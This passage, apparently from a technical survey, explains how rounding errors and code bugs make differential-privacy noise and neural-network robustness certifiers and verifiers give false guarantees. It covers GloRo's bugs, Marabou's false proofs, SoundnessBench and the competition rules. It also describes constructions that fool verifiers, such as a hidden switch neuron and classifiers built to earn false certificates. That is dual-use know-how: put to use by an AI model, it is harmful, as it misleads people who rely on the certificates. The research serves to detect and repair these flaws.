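With λ = 10 and B = 1,000,000, the second term adds less than a billionth to an ε of 0.1. The main drawback is lower accuracy. Every output is a multiple of 16 unless it hits the limit, so rounding can add an error of up to 8 to noise that averages 10 in size. The mechanism also needs a logarithm function that always rounds correctly, and it works only for Laplace noise.

Haney and colleagues proposed a more accurate method called interval refining. It narrows a random interval around the noisy answer until every number in the interval rounds to the same double, then returns that double. The output has the same distribution as an exact Laplace sample centered on the true answer and then rounded. Their Python version produced 30,000 samples per second. But interval refining is not a safe replacement for the noise in every algorithm. For example, the proof of the sparse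 vector technique uses properties of the Laplace distribution that may not hold after rounding.

A program can avoid gaps by adding discrete noise. If the answer is a whole number, it can add whole-number noise, which a computer can do exactly. For other answers, it can use multiples of a fixed step. Google's library samples discrete distributions and rounds to such a step. Haney and colleagues object that this approach requires choosing the step in advance, adds a small δ to the guarantee, and is hard to extend to tools such as the exponential mechanism. They worked for Tumult Labs, which was building its own privacy platform, but anyone can check these technical points.

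Discrete noise doesn't have to make a trained model less accurate. Jin and colleagues trained a digit classifier with discrete Gaussian noise, and with a step of 0.001 it was as accurate as one trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. A program can hide its running time by waiting until a fixed time has passed before returning a result, which made the program 10.5% slower in their test of a private sum. Generating the noise in advance also hides the running time.

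For sums of decimal numbers, Casacuberta and colleagues prefer to convert each value to a whole number of small steps, add the whole numbers, add discrete noise and convert back. This restores the sensitivity the formula assumes, apart from a tiny rounding effect. With steps of size D, the conversion can shift a sum of n values by at most nD/2. For a million values within a range of 100, their recommended step for 64-bit integers is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the error is at most about 0.00001. Overflow does no harm if the noise is also an integer and wraps around in the same way. The overflow attack worked on diffprivlib because the library added floating-point noise to an integer sum.

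**Larger sensitivity bounds.** Developers who must use floating-point sums can increase the assumed sensitivity to cover the rounding. With doubles, this increases the noise by at most 50% for datasets of up to 67 million records. With 32-bit arithmetic, the same formula gives a 50% increase at about 2,900 records, so Casacuberta and colleagues suggest storing data at low precision but keeping the running total in a double. If the number of records is private, the program must also limit how many it adds up and put them in random order.

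By 2022, Google's library already used discrete noise, Tumult Labs had built interval refining into its platform, and OpenDP's maintainers had begun to correct their sums. The Opacus developers had proposed a fix for the leak in their Gaussian noise. Researchers have since produced noise samplers with machine-checked proofs, but a correct sampler does not fix a wrong sensitivity. A 2026 audit by Cebere and colleagues found no problems in OpenDP or Google's library, but this is only weak evidence that their sums are now safe, because these rounding errors appear only with very unusual data.

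## Robustness certifiers and verifiers with wrong bounds or bugs

Robustness certificates can be false for reasons other than rounding. GloRo, the certifier that Leino and colleagues built into their networks, is based on a correct theorem. Yet in one test it reported that a digit classifier was correct and robust on 98.42% of test images, although most of those images had adversarial examples (slightly altered versions that change the classifier's answer). Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, traced the failure to a bug in the code and found a second bug nearby, as well as a rounding flaw.

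### Two bugs in GloRo

GloRo's check, margin > L · r, depends on the Lipschitz constant L, which GloRo calculates by multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices. The norm of a matrix M is the most that M can stretch a vector, or the largest possible value of ‖Mv‖/‖v‖.

For every layer except the last, GloRo estimates the norm by power iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by MᵀM, and then measures how much M stretches the result. Each multiplication turns the vector further toward the direction that M stretches most.

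Over many steps the vector could become too large for the computer to store, so the code divides it by its length at each step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. This is harmless when the length is around 1, but when a layer's weights are tiny, the length can be well below 10⁻⁹. The division then leaves the vector with a length well below 1, and the estimated norm comes out too low.

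Tobler and colleagues illustrate this with a layer whose single weight is 10⁻⁵. Each step multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰, which is a tenth of the added constant. The layer's norm is 10⁻⁵, but GloRo's estimate is about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, or 6% too low.

The error can become much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, with no special protection against small perturbations, to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's true Lipschitz constants stayed almost the same, but GloRo's estimates became far too small.

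At radius 1.58, GloRo reported 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust, all but three of the images the network classified correctly. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13% of the test images can be robust at this radius.

This result refutes the guarantee, but it is little evidence of how the bug affects networks trained in the usual way, because Tobler and colleagues chose the weights to trigger it. They also trained three networks with GloRo's own method, and for these GloRo certified only 0.02 to 0.3 percentage points more images than a verified replacement did. The main danger is that someone could publish a fragile model that GloRo rates as robust.

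**The comparison bug.** The second bug is in GloRo's extra output, which has to score highest whenever the margin is too small to certify. If class j is the winner and yᵢ is the score of class i, this output should be

the largest value of yᵢ + r · Lᵢⱼ over all classes i other than j,

where Lᵢⱼ is the Lipschitz constant for the margin between i and j. The code has to leave out the winner, but it left out every class whose score equals the top score. A rival that ties with the winner therefore drops out of the comparison. If all the classes tie, nothing is left to compare, the extra output becomes minus infinity, and GloRo certifies the answer at any radius.

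A tie should never be certified, because it lies exactly on the boundary between classes. In one of Tobler and colleagues' examples, a two-class network gives both classes a score of 0 at the input 0, and any negative input, however close to 0, changes the answer. The extra output should have been 1.8r, which is enough to reject the answer at every positive radius r.

Ordinary images rarely produce exact ties, so this bug would barely affect published accuracy figures. Tobler and colleagues had to search for inputs that triggered it, and found some for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reported both bugs to GloRo's developers. A machine-checked proof would have caught either bug only if it covered the code.

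### Estimating a norm from below

Power iteration would be a problem for GloRo even without the division bug. The norm of a matrix M is the largest value of ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v, and power iteration calculates this ratio for just one vector. In exact arithmetic, the estimate never exceeds the norm and is usually below it. A Lipschitz constant has to be an upper bound, so stopping power iteration too early can make the certified radius too large.

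A two-by-two matrix shows the effect. Let M have rows (5, 0) and (0, 4). It stretches the first coordinate by 5 and the second by 4, so its norm is 5. If power iteration starts with the vector (1, 3), which has length √10, M turns it into (5, 12), which has length 13. The first estimate is therefore 13/√10, or about 4.11. Multiplying (1, 3) by MᵀM gives (25, 48), which M stretches by a factor of about 4.23, the second estimate. The estimate keeps rising toward 5 but never exceeds it.

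Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector, starting with M₀ = M and repeating

Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it is never smaller than the matrix's norm. After n steps, the estimate is the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm of Mₙ. Each step squares the norm and taking the root undoes this, so the estimate is always an upper bound on the original matrix's norm. In the example, the first estimate is √(25 + 16), or about 6.40. After one step, the matrix has entries 25 and 16 and a Frobenius norm of about 29.7, so the estimate is the square root of that, or about 5.45.

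| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.11 | 6.40 |
| 1 | 4.23 | 5.45 |
| 2 | 4.43 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 5.01 |
| 4 | 4.81 | 5.0001 |

Suppose the winner's margin is the first output of this layer. The input (0.2, 0) has a margin of 1, and moving it by 0.2 can reduce the margin to zero. With L = 4.11, the check passes at radius 0.24, since 4.11 × 0.24 is about 0.99. That certificate is false because a move of 0.22 can change the answer. With the Gram estimate of 5.01, the check passes only up to a radius just below 0.2.

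More steps usually solve the problem in practice, but not always. If power iteration starts with (0, 1) in this example, the vector never turns toward the first coordinate and the estimate stays at 4. A random starting vector is very unlikely to point in exactly the wrong direction, but a guarantee has to cover that case too.

A low estimate for one layer does not always lead to a false certificate, because the product of the layers' norms is usually too high anyway, which can offset the error. That may help explain why GloRo's results on normally trained networks were so close to those of the verified certifier. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's method adequate for training a network but not for certifying its answers in safety-critical use. They write that certifiers often rely on approximations like power iteration, although GloRo is the only one they examined. Attempting a machine-checked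 proof would have exposed this error, since nobody can prove that power iteration gives an upper bound.

### Randomized smoothing with variable noise

In other cases the certifier uses a correct formula where its proof does not apply. Cohen and colleagues proved their formula for the certified radius in randomized smoothing assuming that the noise level σ is the same for every input. A high σ allows large certified radii but makes the classifier less accurate, so other researchers tried to choose the best σ for each input. Some still used the original formula.

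The original proof compares the noisy copies of an input x with those of a nearby input x′. If the noise level σ is constant, the two distributions have the same shape and one is slightly shifted, which limits how much the classifier's votes can change. If σ differs between x and x′, one distribution is also wider than the other, and the proof does not cover this case.

A one-dimensional example shows that the formula can then fail. Suppose the original classifier outputs A for numbers between −1 and 1, and B for all others. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, it outputs A for about 95% of the noisy copies, and the formula gives a certified radius of about 0.85. If the method sets σ = 2 at x′ = 0.1, the original classifier outputs A for only 38% of the noisy copies there. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs B at x′, which is well inside the certified radius.

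Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann argued in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2022) that the certificates from such methods had no formal justification, and that the problem gets worse as inputs have more dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and Gaussian noise in that many dimensions almost always has a length close to 55.4σ, which is about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 30.5 at σ = 0.55. Imagine a classifier that answers A within a distance of 29 from some image and B everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy of that image gets the answer A, and the formula gives a radius of about 1.8. If another image within that radius has σ = 0.55, only 10% higher, almost every noisy copy of it gets the answer B, and the certificate is false.

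Súkeník and colleagues also derived valid certificates for noise levels that vary slowly from one input to the next, but this restriction is severe for large images. *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, by Alfarra and colleagues, instead adds a memory that stores the region certified around each input, and the program gives the same answer to any later input in that region. This makes the certificates valid, but an answer can then depend on earlier inputs.

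A proof checker would have rejected the step that applies the theorem by Cohen and colleagues with a σ that depends on x, because the theorem requires a constant σ.

### Marabou's false 100%

General verifiers are more complicated than certifiers, so they have more places for bugs. Brau and colleagues explain that deciding exactly whether a common type of network is robust at an input is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Many verifiers start with an adversarial attack, since a single counterexample proves that the network isn't robust. If the attack fails, they calculate bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into smaller ones and try again. A mistake in the bounds or the splitting can produce a false proof.

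Researchers have compared these tools at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. Under the current rules, a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. But the organizers usually don't know the correct answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. A false proof therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

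One benchmark in a 2023 verifier competition used vision transformers, image classifiers based on the type of network behind large language models. The developers of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, had proposed the benchmark and removed images for which an attack found an adversarial example, which left the tools almost no chance of finding a counterexample. No participant found one. The developers of another verifier, Marabou, reported that it had proved 100% of the remaining images robust. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), citing the competition's report, notes that this result was later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

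The finding means only that Marabou had not proved the images free of adversarial examples, not that all of them had one. At the 2025 competition, the best tool could prove robustness for only 125 of the benchmark's 200 images.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on problems with known answers. It has 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples. If a verifier reports that a network is robust in a region that contains one of these counterexamples, the verifier has a bug.

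The difficulty was to hide the counterexamples from the attacks that verifiers run first. Zhou and colleagues used random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and assigned each one to one of two classes at random. A perturbation may change every number by up to a fixed limit, either 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, they chose ten inputs and picked a random point near the edge of the allowed region around each, with every number changed by at least 98% of the limit. They then trained the network with two goals:

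- At the ten planted points, the wrong class should win, but only by a tiny margin. With a larger margin, attacks found the counterexamples more easily.
- Everywhere else in the allowed regions, the correct class should win. To achieve this, the researchers repeatedly attacked the network during training and taught it the correct answer at the points that the attack found.

These goals conflict because correcting the network at one point often breaks it at another. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept training on the points from the last 300 rounds of attacks. In a test on four kinds of network, no counterexample stayed hidden when they trained only on points from the latest round.

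After training, the researchers attacked the networks again with much stronger methods and discarded every planted counterexample the attacks found, leaving 206 of the original 260. One network lost all ten of its counterexamples, so it can't be used to expose false proofs. The remaining counterexamples lie in very small misclassified regions. In two networks that the researchers measured, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was below 0.001. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary problems without planted counterexamples, so a developer can't assume that every "proved" answer is wrong.

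Three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested produced false proofs.

| Type of network | Numbers per input | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, limit 0.2 | 75 | 1 | α,β-CROWN 1, NeuralSAT 1 |
| Average pooling, limit 0.5 | 25 | 9 | α,β-CROWN 9, NeuralSAT 9 |
| Tanh, limit 0.2 | 75 | 10 | Marabou 10 |
| Vision transformer, limit 0.2 | 25 | 10 | Marabou 9 |
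| Vision transformer, limit 0.2 | 75 | 10 | Marabou 10 |

The Marabou figures are for its 2023 version. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have two ways of splitting a problem, and the table gives the worse result. In the second row, the other way produced six false proofs with α,β-CROWN and three with NeuralSAT. The fourth verifier (PyRAT) and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, though neither could handle the vision transformers.

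**Average pooling bug in auto_LiRPA.** The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to calculate bounds. An average pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the average of the numbers inside. auto_LiRPA calculated bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, when the window moved by a different distance. For example, on a row of six numbers, a window three wide that moves by three averages numbers 1 to 3 and then 4 to 6. If it moves by two, it averages 1 to 3 and then 3 to 5. Both layers have two outputs, but bounds for one don't apply to the other.

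When two verifiers share a library, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Both verifiers proved the same false properties, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the bug. The library's developers fixed it after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. A machine-checked proof of the library's bounds would also have caught the bug if it treated the window's width and movement as separate numbers.

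The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown. Its developers suspect a bug in how it works with part of Gurobi, a commercial optimization program.

A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, they shrank the allowed input region and the bounds inside the network by some percentage. A reduction of just over 2% would have excluded the planted counterexamples from the region, but on the four networks they tried, neither tool produced a false proof until the reduction reached at least 26%. This is probably because these networks are hard to verify even with the bugs, so the tools ran out of time before they could prove anything.

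### Wrong answers at the 2025 competition

The 2025 competition included 50 problems based on SoundnessBench, all with planted counterexamples. Counterexamples can be used to catch false proofs, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that some worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. They therefore scored the results twice. The strict scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organizers' computer, while the lenient scoring allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

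| Tool | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, lenient | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | indoor object recognition |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | sentence classification |

These main-track totals overstate the number of false proofs because they include reported violations without a valid counterexample. Most of SobolBox's wrong answers aren't broken guarantees either, because the tool tests a sample of points and draws conclusions about the rest, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound.

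NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark with a score of 100 under the strict scoring, but scored 0 under the lenient scoring. The benchmark had 200 problems based on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the problems, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. The strict scoring credited both tools anyway, while the lenient scoring counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. One of NNV's methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

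The same thing happened on SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 problems, while NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. All 30 proofs counted as correct under the strict scoring and as wrong under the lenient one. According to the benchmark's description, any reported proof was probably due to a bug. But the counterexamples count only with a tolerance, which weakens the evidence, because the disagreement could come from rounding rather than a mistake in the verifiers' logic. α,β-CROWN's developers also supplied the benchmark, which makes its perfect score less impressive.

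Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers that don't depend on hidden counterexamples. It encodes 100 logic formulas, half of which have a solution, as networks that each produce a certain output only if the formula has one. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA all answered every problem correctly, so the benchmark did not reveal the trouble that two of them had on SoundnessBench.

### New rules in 2026

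The organizers changed the rules again for 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that a tolerance can change the problem itself. If it enlarges the allowed region, a property that was true may become false, and a tool with a correct proof could lose points. Under the new rules, a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the allowed region, and the organizers run the network on it with fixed software versions. There are then two ways for it to count:

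- If the network's output violates the property exactly, any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but tools that reported a proof lose nothing.

This rule protects correct proofs from borderline counterexamples, but it also means a false proof gets no penalty if all the known counterexamples are borderline. The disputed SoundnessBench proofs from 2025 would probably have received no penalty. The organizers call the rule a compromise because even their reference software rounds its results.

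The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 problems and two networks, and only some of the problems have planted counterexamples. In 2025, according to the public description, every problem had one, so developers knew the right answer in advance.

Independent tests may become more important as AI makes verifiers easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Verifiers can also check themselves for some errors. ACT, another participant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within its calculated bounds. A check like this might have caught the average pooling bug without planted counterexamples, although passing it doesn't prove that the bounds are right.

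Kaulen and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to output a proof, which another program can check, whenever they report that a property holds. An invalid proof would then fail the check even if nobody could find a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers.

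## Rounding errors that defeat robustness certificates

A certifier with a correct theorem and no coding mistakes can still issue false certificates, because both the certifier and the network round their results. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) presents a digit classifier for which a leading verifier computed an error rate of 4.38% under small perturbations, when the true rate was 100%.

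### Two places where rounding enters

Rounding can affect the certifier's own calculation or the network's execution. A computer that keeps only three significant decimal digits can illustrate both.

Suppose a classifier takes one number x and chooses its answer by the sign of 3x − 2. At x = 0, the answer stays the same for any input less than 2/3 away. The computer rounds 2/3 up to 0.667 and certifies that as the radius. But 3 × 0.667 − 2 is 0.001, so the input 0.667 gets the other answer. The certificate is false even if the classifier runs in exact arithmetic.

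Now suppose the certifier is exact but the network runs on the three-digit computer. At some input within the certified radius, the score for class A is the sum 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100, and the score for class B is 0.5. In real arithmetic, A scores 0.8 and wins by a margin of 0.3. The computer rounds 100.4 to 100 each time it adds 0.4, so A scores 0. The margin becomes −0.5, and the network outputs B.

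### Certified radii that round up

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for inputs that lie inside a certified radius but get a different answer. They started with linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The certified radius is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

This formula gives the exact distance to the point where the answer changes, so any upward rounding makes the certificate false.

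Measuring the distance between two inputs also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two standards of success. In their weaker threat model, the distance computed by ordinary floating-point software has to be within the radius. In the stronger one, a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance has to be within the radius.

| Target | Success, weaker model | Success, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
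| Random linear classifiers | over 50% | about 5% |
| Linear SVMs on MNIST, highest of 45 pairs of digits | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Small neural network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Ordinary neural network, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| Neural network with positive hidden weights, same solver | 60.76% | not tested |

A support vector machine (SVM) is a standard way to train a classifier. For random classifiers, the weaker model's success rate levels off around 50%, probably because rounding increases the computed radius about half the time and decreases it the other half.

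The stronger model provides much better evidence, because under the weaker one a "success" may only mean that the software underestimated the distance and the altered input is really outside the radius. The 0.16% for SVMs is about three of the roughly 2,000 test images for that pair of digits, but the formula allows none. The neural network results show that the verifiers and ordinary distance calculations contradict each other, but not that the altered images were truly within the certified distance.

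Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, but this figure is weak evidence about rounding. It comes from a test with only 100 noisy copies per image, and the rate fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies. They tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted a success if any of them changed the answer, so sampling error probably explains much of the result.

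Besides the two bugs in GloRo's code, Tobler and colleagues found that rounding makes GloRo compute a Lipschitz constant L of 0 for networks with very tiny weights. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller becomes 0. For example, squaring 10⁻²³, as a program might do when calculating a vector's length, gives 0. When L = 0, the check margin > L · r passes for any positive margin, so GloRo certifies the answer at any radius.

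Someone could trigger this flaw by rescaling the weights, as with the division bug. Tobler and colleagues avoided the problem by using exact fractions in their own certifier, but according to Murray, calculating the norms for their CIFAR-10 network this way took tens of hours. A machine-checked proof would have caught GloRo's zeros or the rounded-up radii only if it modeled the certifier's actual arithmetic.

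### False proofs from complete verifiers

A complete verifier can always decide whether a property holds, given enough time. Unlike a Lipschitz check, it doesn't overestimate how much the network's output can change, so it has no safety margin to absorb rounding errors.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns robustness checking into an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to a commercial solver. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a standard robust training method and did not tamper with the weights. For each dataset, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the allowed region for an image that the running network classified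 differently.

They repeated the search for five programs that PyTorch can use to compute a convolution, the main operation in these networks.

| Convolution program | False proofs, MNIST (of 32) | False proofs, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
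| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

In total, they refuted MIPVerify's answer in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm did worst because it has larger rounding errors than the others, though it is faster. In the examples they published, the wrong class scored higher than the correct one by less than 0.000004 with the other programs and by up to 0.0007 with Winograd.

These are real counterexamples on ordinary networks, but Jia and Rinard chose the darkened images to be as close as possible to failing. The same search did not work against CROWN, a verifier that overestimates changes in the output. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust and none of the darkened ones. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network. In exact arithmetic, one of its neurons always outputs 0 in the allowed region. In floating-point arithmetic, the neuron's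 output could rise slightly above 0, which was enough to change the answer with all five programs.

Zombori and colleagues designed networks to mislead MIPVerify. The key neuron adds a huge number (above 2⁵³), its negative and 1. The result is 1 if the program adds the 1 last, but rounding can make it 0 if the program adds the 1 earlier. Zombori and colleagues assumed that the deployed network adds the 1 last, but the solver inside MIPVerify uses its own order, which users can't easily control. The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

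They then used the neuron as a switch in an existing digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier gives the next digit instead of its usual answer. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, and the verified property allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1. An attacker can therefore make every correct answer wrong, so the true error rate is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the switch.

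Zombori and colleagues also proposed defending networks by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This left accuracy at 98.11% but stopped the huge numbers from canceling. The change permanently disables the switch in about half of all cases. In the rest, the switch still works, but the verifier can usually detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify exposed the switch on 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expected other numerical attacks to get past this defense.

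A machine-checked proof about the network in real arithmetic would not have revealed Jia and Rinard's counterexamples, but it would have exposed the switch, because the key neuron's sum is 1 in real arithmetic.

### Noisy inputs in randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the rounding problem arises when the program adds noise to the input. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) showed that the last digits of a noisy input can reveal which input it came from, much as they do when noise is added to protect privacy.

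The simplest classifier in the paper takes one number, subtracts a constant a, adds a back and checks whether the result equals the original number. On the three-digit computer with a = 1, the input 0.046 passes because it becomes −0.954 and then 0.046 again. The input 0.0457 fails because the computer rounds −0.9543 to −0.954 and then gets 0.046. Adding noise to 1 can produce 0.046 but not 0.0457, while adding noise to 0 can produce either.

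With a = 210/255 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, nearly all of 100,000 noisy copies of a passed the check, and the standard formula gave a certified radius of 1.26. The input 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82 from a, but only 46% of its noisy copies passed, so the smoothed classifier gives it the other answer. If the theorem had applied, at least 81% would have passed. The theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of nearby inputs, and rounding removes part of that overlap.

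The problem gets worse for images because any one pixel value can be enough to tell two images apart. If each of 1,536 pixel values has a 99% chance of being one that a slightly different image could also have produced, the chance that all of them are is 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. Sampling around one image then gives almost no information about the other.

Voráček and Hein built a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier that had certificates of radius 3 for all 1,000 test images they used, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warned that a company could use such a classifier to obtain false certificates for a known test set.

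Voráček and Hein's repair rounds the noisy pixels to whole numbers, since digital images already consist of whole numbers from 0 to 255. The program calculates the probability of each whole number to high precision and uses random integers to pick one, rather than adding noise and then rounding. This has the same effect as smoothing a classifier that starts by rounding its input. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any original classifier, so it covers this one. Rounding errors inside the network don't invalidate the certificate, provided the deployed network runs the same way as the certified one.

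In the example with a certified radius of 1.26, the repaired method certifies only 0.6, which is less than the distance of 0.82. When the program reused the same noise for every image, the repaired method took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard method. With fresh noise, it took 31.7 seconds. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid, but if one certificate fails by chance, others are more likely to fail too.

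### Interval arithmetic and its cost

No fixed safety margin subtracted from every certified radius is always large enough to cover the rounding error. Jin and colleagues easily constructed linear classifiers whose certified radius was too large by more than 0.1. With inputs in the billions, the error reached about 1,000.

The main alternative is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and after every operation rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. On the three-digit computer, 2/3 becomes the interval from 0.666 to 0.667. A certifier that reports the lower bound can't overstate the radius. When Jin and colleagues used this method for random linear classifiers, the success rate of their attacks fell to 0% in both threat models.

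Intervals can also cover rounding in the network's execution. For the sum 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100, the three-digit computer gets

- [100, 101] after adding the first 0.4;
- [100, 102] after adding the second;
- [0, 2] after subtracting 100.

The final interval contains both the true score of 0.8 and the rounded score of 0. Class B's score of 0.5 falls within that interval, so either class could win, and the certifier correctly issues no certificate.

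The intervals widen with every operation, so the tool also rejects many answers that are in fact robust. It also has to store two numbers instead of one and do at least twice as much arithmetic. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), PyRAT's outward rounding works only on ordinary processors, and users can turn it off for speed. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) used intervals in GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics processors. They couldn't use existing libraries for matrix multiplication, so they wrote their own code. GPUPoly still proved the robustness of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds.

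Murray measured how many proofs outward rounding costs GPUPoly. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and the tool proved robust. It also includes Murray's own certifier, which calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs anywhere within the radius and requires that much extra margin. (EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters.)

| Network | GPUPoly, 64-bit | GPUPoly, 32-bit | Murray's certifier, 64-bit | Murray's certifier, 32-bit |
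|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 95.40 | 95.17 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 79.54 | 78.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 35.95 | 16.96 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 0.00 | 75.37 | 74.54 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.00 | 71.25 | 68.33 |

The two tools measure distance differently, so each tool's 32-bit results are best compared with its own 64-bit results. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any proofs when it accounted for rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly lost almost all its proofs on four of the five networks. Murray's certifier lost less than three percentage points on every network except CIFAR-10. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool could prove anything.

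### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Interval arithmetic protects a deployed network only if the tool models how that network does its arithmetic. Suppose the tool calculates the same sum in the order 100 − 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. Every step is exact, so the interval contains only 0.8, and the tool certifies that A beats B. A deployed network that adds the terms from left to right in the original order still gets 0 and outputs B.

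A difference in precision has the same effect. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. A tool that works in 64 bits gets an interval containing only 1, which excludes the 32-bit result of 0.

Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks whose behavior changes with the order or precision of the machine's operations, whereas the switch that Zombori and colleagues designed responds to a pixel. A network can therefore behave well under the conditions that the verifier assumes and badly on the machine that runs it. They tested several well-known verifiers, and all of them gave wrong results for these networks. Szász and colleagues also proved that interval analysis and its variants don't guarantee practical soundness, meaning correct bounds on the deployed network's actual output.

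A verifier often has no information about the machine that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the common file formats for exchanging networks leave out most implementation details, including number formats and numerical optimizations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) adds that converting a network to one such format, ONNX, is still largely manual and unverified. Zombori and colleagues warn that even on a known machine, a parallel program may add the same numbers in a huge number of orders.

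Müller and colleagues designed GPUPoly to cover every order of operations and every rounding mode. But its 64-bit proofs don't cover a network that runs in 32 bits, and its 32-bit analysis lost nearly all its proofs in Murray's tests. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness requires much more computation than theoretical soundness.

Another option is to verify the network's program code instead of an idealized network, which can reveal errors that don't appear in the mathematical description. For example, in real arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use, never decreases as x grows, but its 32-bit version sometimes does. According to Murray, however, tools that verify code can handle only small networks.

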